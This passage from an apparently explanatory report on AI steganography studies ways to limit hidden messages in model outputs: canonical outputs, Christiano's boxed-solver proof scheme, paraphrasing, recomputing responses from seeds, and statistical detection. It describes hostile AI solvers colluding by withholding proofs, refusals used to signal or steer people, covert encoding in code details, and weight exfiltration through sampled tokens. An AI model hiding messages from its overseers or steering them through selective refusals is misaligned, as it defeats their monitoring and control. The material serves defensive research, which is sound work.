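These methods can also miss leaks that occur while a program is running. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that methods designed for sequential programs ignore intermediate steps. When programs run concurrently, one can observe another partway through, and a proof about only the start and end of a run does not cover such leaks.

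### An interface with K canonical outputs

Since nobody can prove how a language model chooses, Pandey and colleagues limit what the receiver gets to see. They tested this on incident routing, using 64 invented records and a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They built a sender whose choice of message depended on a private bit, and a decoder recovered the bit from each of the 8,192 test messages. The sender still named the right route in 98.60% of them, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender.

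They then put a simple program between the sender and the receiver. It reads the route from each message and passes on a fixed text for that route, or REJECT if it finds none. These fixed texts are the canonical outputs, and there are *K* = 17 of them, one for each of the 16 routes plus REJECT. The receiver already used only the route, so its decisions stay the same.

A receiver who sees one of *K* outputs learns at most log₂ *K* bits, here about 4.09. That is the log₂ *N* bound again, and it isn't much help with the private bit. Naming one of 16 equally likely routes already takes 4 bits, and a sender willing to name wrong routes could use all 4.09 for something else. Pandey and colleagues therefore prove a tighter bound that depends on how often the sender is wrong. If the canonical output differs from the correct one with probability ε, the output reveals at most

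*h*₂(ε) + ε log₂(*K* − 1)

bits about the rest of the record to someone who already knows the correct route. Such a person can learn only whether the message was wrong and, if so, which of the *K* − 1 wrong outputs it was. Learning whether it was wrong is worth at most *h*₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits. Learning which wrong output it was adds at most log₂(*K* − 1) bits, but only in the fraction ε of cases where there was an error.

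In the experiment, 115 of the 8,192 messages were wrong, so ε was 1.40%. The two terms come to about 0.107 and 0.056 bits, for a total of 0.163. The limit is lower for a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route. A correct message doesn't help a decoder guess such a bit, so the decoder can beat 50% only through the errors, and by at most ε. The output then reveals at most 2ε bits, or 0.028. Allowing for chance in the measured error rate raises this limit to 0.033 bits. The decoder that had recovered every bit before the program was in place was right 49.95% of the time afterward, and no other decoder could have done better than 51.40% on those messages.

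This bound is stronger evidence than a failed search for hidden messages, because it covers every possible decoder. It holds even if the sender and the receiver share a secret key. The bound is zero if the sender makes no errors. A sender can leak more only by misrouting more incidents, which the user can measure by checking a sample.

The guarantee depends on the program in the middle, which must therefore be trusted, and it counts only the information in a message's content, not in its timing. It also applies to each message separately, and the bits can add up over several messages. Seven messages at 0.163 bits each allow 1.14 bits, so the general bound no longer rules out the loss of a whole bit. One bit is enough to reveal some secrets completely, such as whether a medical record contains a particular diagnosis.

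Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not extend to receivers who need free text. Such an interface would work for a user who only needs to know which of four standard sorting methods to run, with *K* = 4 and a limit of two bits. Before it could work for a user who wants the source file and its proof, someone would have to reduce the many acceptable ways of writing them to a short list.

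## Allowing only one acceptable answer

Pandey and colleagues could limit each of their sender's messages to one of 17 fixed texts because the receiver needed only a route. A user who wants a source file and a proof has to narrow the choice some other way, ideally to a single acceptable answer, which leaves log₂ 1 = 0 bits for a hidden message. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano considers problems with one correct answer that a program can verify. A user can ask even a hostile system for that answer and look at the reply only if the program accepts it. For problems with several correct answers, his next post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a procedure meant to let only one of them through.

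### Recovering a proof from yes-or-no answers

Christiano imagines a genie in a bottle, far more intelligent than all human scientists combined and determined to destroy human civilization. In plainer terms, it is a capable but hostile solver, and the user wants it to prove a theorem. The user controls it as follows:

- The solver can send messages only to a filter, a program that contains a proof checker. The filter tells the user whether it received a valid proof that meets the user's conditions, and nothing else.
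- The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the end of the ten minutes, so the solver cannot signal through its timing.
- If the solver supplied a proof, the user releases it into another world, from which it cannot affect ours. Otherwise the user destroys it. By assumption, the solver cares about its release more than anything else.
- The user can create new solvers at will and puts each question to a fresh one.

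The user first finds the length of the shortest proof by asking for a proof one bit long, then two bits, and so on until a solver succeeds. The user then finds the bits one at a time by asking for a proof of that length that starts with a given string. Suppose, unrealistically, that the theorem's shortest proofs are four bits long and that there are exactly two of them, 0110 and 1011.

| Can you find a proof that … | Answer | What the user now knows |
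|---|---|---|
| is 1 bit long? 2 bits? 3 bits? | no, three times | it has more than 3 bits |
| is 4 bits long? | yes | it has 4 bits |
| starts with 0? | yes | 0 |
| starts with 00? | no | 01 |
| starts with 010? | no | 011 |
| starts with 0110? | yes | 0110 |

The result is the shortest proof and, among proofs of that length, the alphabetically first, counting 0 before 1.

If the user had asked for a proof, the solver could have picked whichever of the two served its goals. Here it cannot fake a yes, because the filter reports yes only after checking a proof. It can fake a no by withholding a proof, but then the user destroys the solver. So a solver that cares most about its release will supply a proof whenever it can find one. The answers then depend only on which proofs the solvers can find, so the solvers' preferences don't influence which proof emerges.

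The procedure finds the shortest proof the solvers can discover, which may not be the shortest that exists. A commenter suggested also asking for a second proof that no shorter one exists. Christiano replied that even people who could prove the Riemann hypothesis probably couldn't prove that their proof was the shortest.

All of this assumes that only the filter's one bit gets out. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes running the solver under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run an encrypted program without exposing anything about it except its length. Everything the solver writes stays encrypted, and the user decrypts only the filter's yes or no. Christiano acknowledges that the known schemes were very inefficient and that the key might leak through radiation from the computer that handles it.

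### Two thousand questions or twenty

The simple method takes about two questions per bit, one for the length and one for the digit. A 1,000-bit proof would take about 2,000 questions, or two weeks at ten minutes each. That is far better than checking up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, but 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. A 10,000-byte file, such as the sorting routine with its proof, would take 160,000 questions and about three years.

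Christiano also sketches a much faster method, which needs about 20 questions for a 1,000-bit proof:

1. Find the length by repeated halving. The user asks for a proof of at most 500 bits, then at most 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. About ten questions are enough.
2. Add random constraints, each of which half of all possible proofs satisfy. For example, pick some positions at random and toss a coin to decide whether the number of 1s in them must be even or odd. If *N* proofs have the right length, *k* constraints leave about *N*/2ᵏ of them.
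3. Find the largest *k* for which a solver still succeeds, again by halving. Since *N* is at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, this takes about ten more questions. One or two proofs should then remain.
4. Ask a solver for a proof that meets all the constraints, and let the filter pass on the whole proof.

Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about a million cases, far too few to identify a 1,000-bit proof, so the last message has to contain the proof itself. This is also the riskiest step, because if two proofs remained, the solver could send one bit by choosing between them. Christiano says a careful design makes the chance of error negligible. The final proof is random rather than the alphabetically first. By his estimate, a proof a trillion bits long would take about 80 questions, or a little over 13 hours.

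### Solvers that withhold answers

The argument assumes that each solver acts only in its own interest. In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the solvers might cooperate without communicating, since each could recognize that the others were in the same position and predict their choices. Another commenter, jsteinhardt, explained how this would defeat the procedure. The solvers could all aim for the alphabetically first proof that contains some harmful message, and answer no whenever they could only supply proofs without it.

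In the four-bit example, suppose 1011 contains the message and 0110 does not. The solver asked for a proof that starts with 0 has one but withholds it. The filter reports no, so the user concludes that the proof starts with 1. The remaining questions lead to 1011, even if every other solver answers truthfully. By giving up one solver's release, the solvers can again choose which proof the user receives, which the procedure was meant to prevent.

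Christiano first replied that no solver would make this sacrifice, because nothing the others did later could make up for its own destruction. The commenter jimrandomh added that this is not a prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better by cooperating than by both looking after themselves. A solver that puts its release first prefers that everyone answer truthfully.

Vladimir Nesov asked why the user shouldn't just ask for the shortest proof in plain English, if the solvers have such a good reason to be honest. Christiano answered that the user can punish a lie only if the user detects it. The filter can verify a proof, but it can't verify a claim that no shorter one exists. That explains why he splits the request into many questions, but not why the solvers would refuse to cooperate with one another.

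About two years later, Wei Dai challenged the claim that no solver would sacrifice itself. His comment refers to *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, which imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. Who controls the universe depends on the millionth digit of π:

- If the digit is odd, the paperclip agent has control, and the universe can produce 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples.
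- If it is even, the staple agent has control, and the universe can produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

Before learning the digit, both agents would gain by promising to hand over control, because a 50% chance of 10²⁰ is better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. The digit turns out to be odd. If the paperclip agent now keeps its promise, it gets no paperclips.

The solvers may face a similar bargain. Before they look for proofs, none of them knows which will have to withhold one and which will benefit. One possible benefit, suggested by the commenter nshepperd, is that the hidden message leads people to create an unconfined AI that gives every solver some of what it wants. All the solvers might then favour a policy of withholding. A solver that follows the policy it would have chosen in advance will keep to it even after learning that it is the one to be destroyed, and even if, as Christiano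 had argued, it can gain nothing by withholding once it has to choose.

The commenter cousin_it compared Yudkowsky's objection to scenarios from earlier discussions with Wei Dai, in which a confined AI reasons about the outside world and conspires with other AIs. Christiano eventually accepted the criticism and added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referring readers to Wei Dai's and cousin_it's comments.

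The objection shows that the guarantee depends on how a system much more intelligent than the user makes decisions, and nobody knows how to prove the necessary facts about that. It does not show that real solvers would coordinate. Jimrandomh also had doubts about the incentive, because a solver that took over the world might find a way to undo its punishment. Another commenter, Alexei, suggested that if the solvers are similar enough, they may all come to the same conclusion without elaborate bargaining. This is a particular concern for a user who puts every question to a fresh copy of one model, because the copies share whatever tendency the model has to withhold answers.

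### When a typical answer is harmful

The answer could do harm even if the solvers had no influence over it. Christiano gives the example of a cure for cancer. If almost every treatment that meets the user's conditions would also wipe out humanity, the alphabetically first one probably would too.

Allowing only one answer doesn't repair a weak specification, and a rule that selects the shortest answer can make the user more likely to get one that exploits the weakness. Under the faulty specification LC0033, the shortest acceptable file is probably one that returns the empty list, since that routine and its proof are both very short. With the full specification, the rule would tend to favour simple sorting methods, which are often slow on long lists.

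### Requiring a proof of "no"

In Christiano's procedure, a solver can withhold a proof undetected because it never has to justify a negative answer. The filter's output is the same whether the solver failed to find a proof or withheld one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) proposes using interactive proofs to require proof of negative answers too. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers a series of questions from a much weaker verifier, which chooses some of them at random.

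Suppose someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, the person answering could only guess, and would be right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend is therefore convinced that the balls differ, although she can't see the difference herself.

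Interactive proofs of this kind can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, no matter how long it took. One such question is which of the shortest proofs comes first alphabetically, because a computer could go through the candidates in order and reuse the same memory for each. In the four-bit example, a solver that withheld 0110 would have to convince the verifier that no proof starts with 0. This is false, so the solver would almost certainly fail, and the question would stay open. The user would therefore get either the one correct answer or no answer.

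It is unclear how much extra work this would require of the solver. *How to Avoid Debate*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, develops interactive proofs with a single AI system as the prover. It notes that earlier results do not carry over directly when the computation consults something external, such as human judgment or the web. Many of the tasks people give AI systems require this kind of consultation, although sorting a list does not.

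### Releasing one bit and discarding the proof

The user can also ask only whether the theorem has a proof. The AI system sends its proof to a checker, which reports one bit and deletes the proof. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky and others, is named after the standard axioms of set theory and ends with this design. Bob, a character who has found fault with every earlier proposal, agrees that this one might work but says it is now useless, because most of the work in his field is thinking up theorems, not proving them. If the AI could also suggest theorems, it would again have plenty of room to influence people.

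Bob's objection is weaker when the task is checking a program. Knowing only that a correct sorting routine exists is no use, but an engineer who has already written a routine can have the AI system prove that it meets the specification. The checker outputs one bit, and the engineer runs code that the system had no part in writing. However, the engineer has to write the routine, which may be the work they hoped to avoid.

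The bit is only as reliable as the checker. The faults found in Lean in 2026 show that even a widely used checker can have bugs. In 2010, jimrandomh had claimed that bug-free checkers already existed, in reply to someone who doubted they could. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, anyone who reviewed Kumar's false proof about the Collatz conjecture could find the cheat. But nobody can review a proof after the checker has deleted it, so the user should run several independent checkers before then.

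### Canonical forms for data, code and proofs

Engineers often agree on one way to write equivalent outputs, called the canonical form, for ordinary reasons such as making two files easy to compare. For example, the fraction 1/2 is the canonical form of 2/4 and 50/100.

JSON, a common text format for data, lets a program list the fields of a record in any order, add spaces, and write the number one as 1, 1.0 or 1e0. A published standard for canonical JSON sorts the fields, removes the spaces and allows only one way to write each number. If the user converts the sorted list to this form, a Python routine can no longer hide bits by returning 1.0 instead of 1.

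Source code formatters adjust spacing and line breaks according to fixed rules, but many leave some of the layout to the programmer. Gofmt, the standard formatter for Go, keeps a single blank line between two statements if the programmer put one there, so each gap between statements can still carry one bit of a hidden message. A stricter tool would convert the program to a syntax tree, which records its structure without its layout, and print new text from the tree. It could also delete the comments, rename the variables *v*1, *v*2 and so on in order of appearance, and sort statements whose order doesn't matter.

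These rules remove choices between ways of writing the same program, but not the choice of which program to write. A formatter can tidy both a merge sort and an insertion sort, and a reader can still tell them apart. Similarly, to prove that 12 is divisible by 2 or by 3, a system can show either that it is divisible by 2 or that it is divisible by 3, and changing the layout does not turn one proof into the other.

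No tool can remove every substantive choice in how a program is written. Such a tool would have to convert all programs with the same behaviour to one canonical form. Anyone could then check whether two programs behave alike by converting both and comparing the results, but it follows from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no program can decide this in every case.

The user therefore has to settle substantive choices in the specification, such as by requiring a merge sort that always splits the list in the middle and puts the extra number in the first half if the count is odd. A similar rule can break ties between equally good answers. When a program sorts people by surname, the specification can require it to keep two people named Smith in their original order. Anyone can check this rule by comparing the input with the output. A rule requiring the shortest correct program would be worse,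 because the user would have to trust the system's claim that it found nothing shorter, as in Christiano's procedure.

### Reproducible builds

A compiler translates source code into machine code that a computer can run. Compiling the same source twice can produce two different files, because the tools may record the time or the folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. An AI system that delivered a compiled program could hide information in these details.

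In a reproducible build, the developers fix these details so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The user can ignore the AI system's compiled program and build their own. Several people can also build it independently and compare short fingerprints of their files, which would reveal whether someone had tampered with one copy.

Reproducible builds allow only one compiled file for a given source, but the AI system still chooses the source. They also don't protect against a fault in a shared tool. If everyone uses the same tampered compiler, they all get the same tampered program, and the fingerprints match.

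### What remains in the sorting file

In the earlier count, the variable names, statement order and delivery time could together carry about 91 bits. The rules above remove all of these choices, along with some that the count left out.

| Choice | Bits before | Rule | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of 20 variables | 60 | rename in order of appearance | 0 |
| Order of 10 statements | 21.8 | sort by a fixed rule | 0 |
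| Second of delivery | 9.2 | release after exactly ten minutes | 0 |
| Comments and spacing | not counted | delete comments, print from the syntax tree | 0 |
| Structure of the proof | not counted | check the proof, then delete it | 0 |
| Sorting method and its details | not counted | none, unless the specification fixes them | unknown |
| Whether a file arrives at all | not counted | none | up to 1 |

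An AI can hide a message in the details of the sorting method. It can write *a* < *b* or *b* > *a*, count up or down in a loop, and store an intermediate result or recalculate it. Ten such choices can carry ten bits. The user can add a rule for each kind of choice they think of, but the guarantee covers only those kinds.

The user should apply the rules with their own tools and then run the proof checker on the resulting file, because a mistake in renaming or reordering could break a correct program. They should keep the converted file rather than reject files that weren't already in canonical form, since each rejection would give the system another way to signal. The main drawback is that a program without comments or meaningful names is hard to maintain. A second model could add new comments and names, but that model would then be choosing the wording.

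### Refusal as a signal

Even if only one file is acceptable, the system can choose to deliver nothing. A refusal is also an outcome, as with the tool requests that Metere counts, so each request can carry up to one bit. If the system normally fails one time in ten, it has to keep to that rate for its refusals to look like ordinary failures, which limits it to about 0.47 bits per request.

A refusal can also steer the user. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes an AI that withholds some answers so that people ask different questions and gradually carry out a plan that suits it. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two partial remedies. People could give problems of varying difficulty to different AIs and look for one that fails where it ought to succeed, but they would need a reliable way to judge difficulty. They could also decide in advance what to ask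 after each possible answer. The AI then couldn't influence what the plan contains, but its refusals would still determine which branch people follow. Only asking the same questions regardless of the answers would prevent that, and this may be too rigid to be useful.

An easier solution for the sorting routine is for the user to keep an ordinary library routine in reserve and use it whenever no acceptable file arrives within ten minutes. Because the specification allows only one list for each input, someone who sees only the returned lists cannot tell which routine produced them, unless they can also measure how long the sorting took.

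## Rewriting or recomputing the output before use

The rules that left the sorting file with few free choices also deleted its comments, and the engineer who maintains the routine will want some back. An explanation or a plan consists almost entirely of free wording like that in comments, and no rule can pick out one acceptable way to write it. Before using such an output, the user can have a trusted party rewrite it, keeping the meaning but replacing the details that could carry a message. Alternatively, someone with access to the model can recompute the output to check whether anyone tampered with how the model chose its words.

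### The least fidelity a user needs

Postal censors often deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random in case they contained a secret message, according to *Provably secure steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002). This crude form of rewriting also damaged innocent letters. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues sought a more measured level of interference in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (2003). They define Minimal Requisite Fidelity as the degree of fidelity that end users still accept but that destroys covert communication.

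For a picture, human perception sets this limit, so a warden can add noise that viewers won't notice. Faint noise was enough to ruin the photographs hidden in CycleGAN's maps. Noise doesn't work for network traffic, because a packet with one wrong digit in its address goes to the wrong machine. Fisk and colleagues therefore use the protocol's specification to work out which details matter. For example, a computer opening a connection under TCP, the internet's usual protocol for reliable delivery, picks a 32-bit starting number, which could carry 32 hidden bits. A warden can substitute a random number and adjust every later packet that refers to it, without disturbing the connection. Fisk and colleagues conclude that such a warden can completely eliminate certain channels. However, Xing, Kang and Chen write in *NetWarden* that all the existing defences slow the network down.

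A warden may need to change only a little of an output to disrupt a hidden message. In *A square-root law for active wardens*, Li and Craver (2011) found that when the sender and receiver share no secret key, the number of errors needed to disrupt the hidden channel grows no faster than the square root of the length of the cover, the innocent-looking content that carries the message. If the cover is a hundred times as long, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so spreading a message over more text makes it more fragile.

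### Paraphrasing with a weaker model

When the output is text, a second language model can paraphrase it before it is used. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, were mainly concerned with messages that a model leaves for itself. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political opinions that matched the user's. The model had to infer the user's politics from a birth year and a remark about liking or disliking the president elected when the user was a certain age. They taught it to begin each answer with one of 18 bland sentences, each standing for an election year. For example, "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand" meant 1972. With these coded sentences, the model matched the user's views 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Starting with one of the sentences at random didn't help.

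They then measured how much of a hidden message survives paraphrasing:

1. A model, usually GPT-4, answers a question while hiding a random string of bits by one of six methods.
2. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrases the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the method tries to recover the string.
4. GPT-4 judges the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing.

The researchers used the weaker model as the paraphraser, because a model that could read the hidden message might also preserve it. They designed the hiding methods themselves rather than having a model do it. If their methods are at least as good as any a model would find, the number of bits that survive paraphrasing is an upper limit for models too.

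Roger and Greenblatt estimated the number of hidden bits by counting how often the whole string survived. A 30-bit string that arrives intact one time in ten counts as about 2.5 bits. This underestimates the total because it ignores partly recovered strings, but two other estimates gave similar results. Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits in an answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost always fewer than two bits remained, or about three bits per kilobyte of text.

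Invented acronyms were among the hardest messages to remove, because the paraphraser couldn't easily distinguish them from real ones. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect a 30-bit message half the time. The decoder detects it and the paraphraser misses it a quarter of the time, so an average of 7.5 bits get through. Roger and Greenblatt reduced this leakage by also penalising answers that looked suspicious.

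Paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of an answer at 2023 prices and 50% to the waiting time. It barely affected the quality of answers to mathematics questions but lowered the score on general questions by 8%.

Messages hidden by newer models survive paraphrasing better. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 hid one of eight colours in each sentence. A decoder identified 95.7% of the colours before paraphrasing and 54.8% afterwards, compared with 12.5% by guessing. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, that is about 39 bits per kilobyte before and 14 after. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting cut the share of hidden messages recovered between AI agents from 98.8% to 45%, but agents whose exchanges were rewritten from the start still reached 75% to 87.5%. Rewriting may therefore be safer for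 a single document than for a long exchange, in which the receiver can learn what survives. Some rewrites also changed facts.

For a document of 10,000 bytes, three bits per kilobyte would leave 30 bits, too few for a payment card number. Fourteen bits per kilobyte would leave 140 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. These rates come from different tasks and may not apply to other text, but they show why a user can't rely on the 2023 figure.

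### Code, proofs and meaning

Prose is easier to rewrite than code because most sentences have many near equivalents and a slight change of emphasis rarely matters, whereas changing one symbol in code can alter the result. Roger and Greenblatt point out that knowing whether two function calls can be swapped may require a deep understanding of the program. A paraphraser chosen for its weakness may lack that understanding and leave the order unchanged, so the order can still carry a bit of hidden information. If a program that uses cryptography contains a large prime number, the paraphraser might flag the number as suspicious but be unable to produce another prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising such choices, for instance by favouring primes from a common cryptographic library.

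The user can check code again after it is rewritten. If the rewriter breaks the sorting routine, the proof checker will reject the new version. An explanation has no such check, so a changed fact can go unnoticed. Proofs are also easy to check again, but they are hard to rewrite thoroughly. Renaming and reordering the steps leaves the main argument in place, and a rewriter who could find a different argument might not have needed the AI system's proof.

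Even a perfect rewriter can't remove a message carried by the output's meaning. If the AI system encodes one bit by recommending either merge sort or insertion sort, every faithful paraphrase still recommends the same algorithm.

Mutual information makes this limit precise. Let *S* be the secret, *M* the meaning of the original text and *Y* the rewritten text. An ideal rewriter would treat all texts with the same meaning alike, producing each possible rewrite with the same probability whichever of them it received. The secret could then affect *Y* only through *M*, so

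*I*(*S*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *M*).

With an ideal paraphraser, the original wording would reveal nothing about the secret, but the meaning still could. A canonical form is the special case in which each meaning has only one possible rewrite. Actual paraphrasers fall short of the ideal because they tend to keep features such as the order of the points. Roger and Greenblatt also expect a weak paraphraser to have trouble replacing an example with a completely different one, so the choice of example could still carry a message.

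### Recomputing a response from its seed

Recomputation leaves the wording unchanged and tests whether a particular model, prompt and set of random numbers produced the response. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. It is meant to stop an attacker who has taken over a company's server from stealing the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies to users.

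A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one using a random number. These random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. In principle, the same model, prompt and seed therefore always give the same response. The proof checker accepts countless sorting files, but this model would write only one of them from a given prompt and seed.

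Suppose the next token is a variable name, and the model gives `left` a probability of 50%, `a` 30% and `first` 20%. One common method lays these probabilities end to end, so `left` covers the range from 0 to 0.5, `a` from 0.5 to 0.8, and `first` from 0.8 to 1. If the seed yields 0.62, the program must pick `a`. If an attacker writes `first` instead to signal a hidden bit, the token won't match the one recomputed from the seed.

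In the proposed system, the company logs every prompt, seed and response, and a separate server checks a random sample of them. The server runs the prompt and the finished response through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the probabilities at every position. It then uses the seed to pick a token at each position and compares that token with the response's token. If the server generated a new response instead, one small early difference could change the rest of the text.

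If 1% of responses contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 responses has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling therefore works well for catching a thief who needs to send many messages. But a single file might never enter the sample, so a user worried about one sorting routine has to make sure the server checks that file.

### The security game

Rinberg and colleagues define what the check must achieve as a game between an attacker and a warden, the program that flags suspicious responses:

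1. A random string of *n* bits stands in for the weights, and the system draws a random seed.
2. The attacker's encoder sees the string and the seed, and writes a response.
3. The warden sees the seed and the response. If it flags the response, the attacker loses.
4. Otherwise, the attacker's decoder reads the response and tries to recover the string. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

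In the version that favours the attacker most, the decoder also knows the seed. If the warden accepts *N* responses for a given seed, the attacker wins with probability at most *N*/2ⁿ, by the same counting as in the log₂ *N* bound. The definition also limits how often the warden may flag an honest response, because a warden that flagged everything would always win.

### Small differences between machines

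*N* would be 1 if computers always did arithmetic identically, but they round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server may change the order depending on how many other requests it is handling.

These differences matter when the random number falls close to a boundary. Suppose the seed yields 0.49995. One machine calculates that `left` covers the range up to 0.5000 and picks it, but another puts the boundary at 0.4999 and picks `a`. The warden has to accept either token, so an attacker can send one bit by choosing between them. About 2% of tokens in the experiments were branching points like this.

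The warden therefore scores each token by how likely rounding differences are to have produced it. In tests on the largest model, about 0.1% of honestly generated tokens got the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second check. The warden classifies a low-scoring token as suspicious if it is among the model's few most likely choices, and as dangerous otherwise.

The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real chats. They counted the tokens that the warden would accept at each position, which gives an upper limit on what any attack could send, rather than trying out attacks. On Qwen3-30B, the largest model, the accepted choices could carry less than 0.5% of the information that an unchecked attacker could send. A theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days. The warden's false alarm rate is less clear.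 The paper's abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, which is a hundred times lower.

The bound protects a terabyte of weights by slowing a thief down, but it is much less helpful for small secrets such as passwords. If it carried over to a 10,000-byte file, a 0.5% limit would still allow 50 bytes of hidden data, or 400 bits, which is enough for three 128-bit encryption keys.

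Checking a response takes less computation than writing it, because the model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one, and the server checks only a sample. The company also needs a second, well-protected server. Rinberg and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's remaining choice of tokens by having the original server follow a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, when several tokens are nearly tied. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its system gives bit-for-bit identical results for the same model, hardware, prompt, seed and settings. This is a company's claim about its own product, but if it is right, an attacker can't use rounding differences to choose between tokens.

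Without a recorded seed, a checker can only run the model again and see whether the new response is similar to the original. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) points out that one rerun can't distinguish a false record from ordinary variation, so it uses the median difference over several reruns. Even then, a match shows that the response is consistent with the model's behaviour, not that the model produced it. Someone who hid a message by choosing among typical responses could pass this check.

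### Honest sampling from a model that hides messages

Recomputation from a seed shows that nobody altered the sampling, but the response may still contain a hidden message because the model itself may be more likely to produce responses that contain one. For example, if the model's weights make its choice of sorting method depend on a secret in the prompt, the checking server, which has the same weights and receives the same prompt, reproduces the signal exactly and the response passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme offers no defence if a model reveals its own weights as intended behaviour.

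Recomputation confirms any output the model produced, whatever caused the model's behaviour. Fable and Astra hid messages in pictures because their prompts told them to, and recomputation with those prompts would have confirmed the results as genuine. It would also have passed the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments, since the teacher model did write them. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes models trained to hide bits in whatever they write. Ordinary further training on about 7,000 examples erased this ability.

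Recomputation still narrows the search for the cause. If rerunning the model with the logged prompt and seed reproduces the response, an investigator can largely rule out a compromised server and concentrate on the model's training and its prompt. The log must contain the full prompt, because if it left out a hidden instruction to use certain variable names, the recomputed response would differ from the original and suggest tampering.

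### What each method must trust

| | Rewriting | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| What the user must trust | the rewriter | the checking server, its copy of the model, the log and the source of the seeds |
| What the method requires | the output | the model's weights, the full prompt, the seed and the output |
| What it stops | most messages in the wording, whatever their source | most messages that someone adds by tampering with the sampling |
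| What can still get through | messages in the meaning and some in the wording | messages from the model itself, and choices within rounding differences |

The rewriter needs enough skill to preserve the meaning, and the user has to trust it not to pass on a hidden message it recognises. It could also add its own message. The user can limit that risk by giving the rewriter only the text, without the confidential material the first model saw. The rewriter then can't reveal more about that material than the original text did.

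Recomputation depends heavily on where the seed comes from. An attacker who can try different seeds can send a message without altering any tokens. After about a thousand attempts, one of the unaltered responses will probably happen to encode the ten bits the attacker wants to send, and it will match its seed perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted source of random seeds and a limit on retries. They also assume that the attacker can't signal through response timing.

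Most users of a commercial model can't recompute its responses because they don't have the weights, so they have to rely on the provider or on an auditor with access from the provider. Anyone who runs an open model can recompute its responses themselves.

A user who can do both should recompute first, because rewritten text no longer matches the output recomputed from its seed. For the sorting file, recomputation would detect variable names that an intruder had altered on the server. Rewriting the comments would then remove most of what the model itself might have hidden in their wording, but neither step would change the model's choice of sorting method.

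## Looking for hidden messages in an output

After recomputing and rewriting the file, the user can still search it for signs of a message, but the search requires knowing what files without messages look like.

### Comparing a file with innocent ones

The cover distribution describes how often each possible output occurs when nobody is hiding anything. As in the earlier count of variable names, suppose programmers choose one of eight names 65% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. In a file with 20 such variables, the common name appears about 13 times. A sender who used all eight equally often would use the common name only two or three times, and counting the names would reveal the difference.

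The comparison has to cover whole files, not just single names. Programmers who call one variable `left` usually call another `right`. A sender who chose each name independently would break up such pairs, even if each name appeared as often as it normally does.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two hypotheses. A text comes either from the cover distribution *C* or from *S*, the distribution of texts that carry messages. Their relative entropy measures how far apart they are:

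*D*(*C*‖*S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log₂ (*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)),

where the sum runs over all possible texts *x*. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If names are independent, the sender who uses all eight equally often has a relative entropy of about 1.08 bits per variable, or nearly 22 bits for the file.

The relative entropy, *D*, limits every possible detector. A detector that never flags an innocent text must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the texts with hidden messages. If *D* is 0.01 bits, it must miss at least 99.3% of them. Relative entropy adds up over independent texts, so a detector that examines batches of 100 must miss at least 50% of the batches with hidden messages. A sender who imitates innocent text slightly imperfectly is therefore safer sending fewer texts.

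If *D* is zero, collecting more texts doesn't help. Hiding a message doesn't change how likely any given text is to appear, so a test that flags 1% of texts without messages also flags 1% of texts with them. Wang and Moulin write in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message.

### Perfect security

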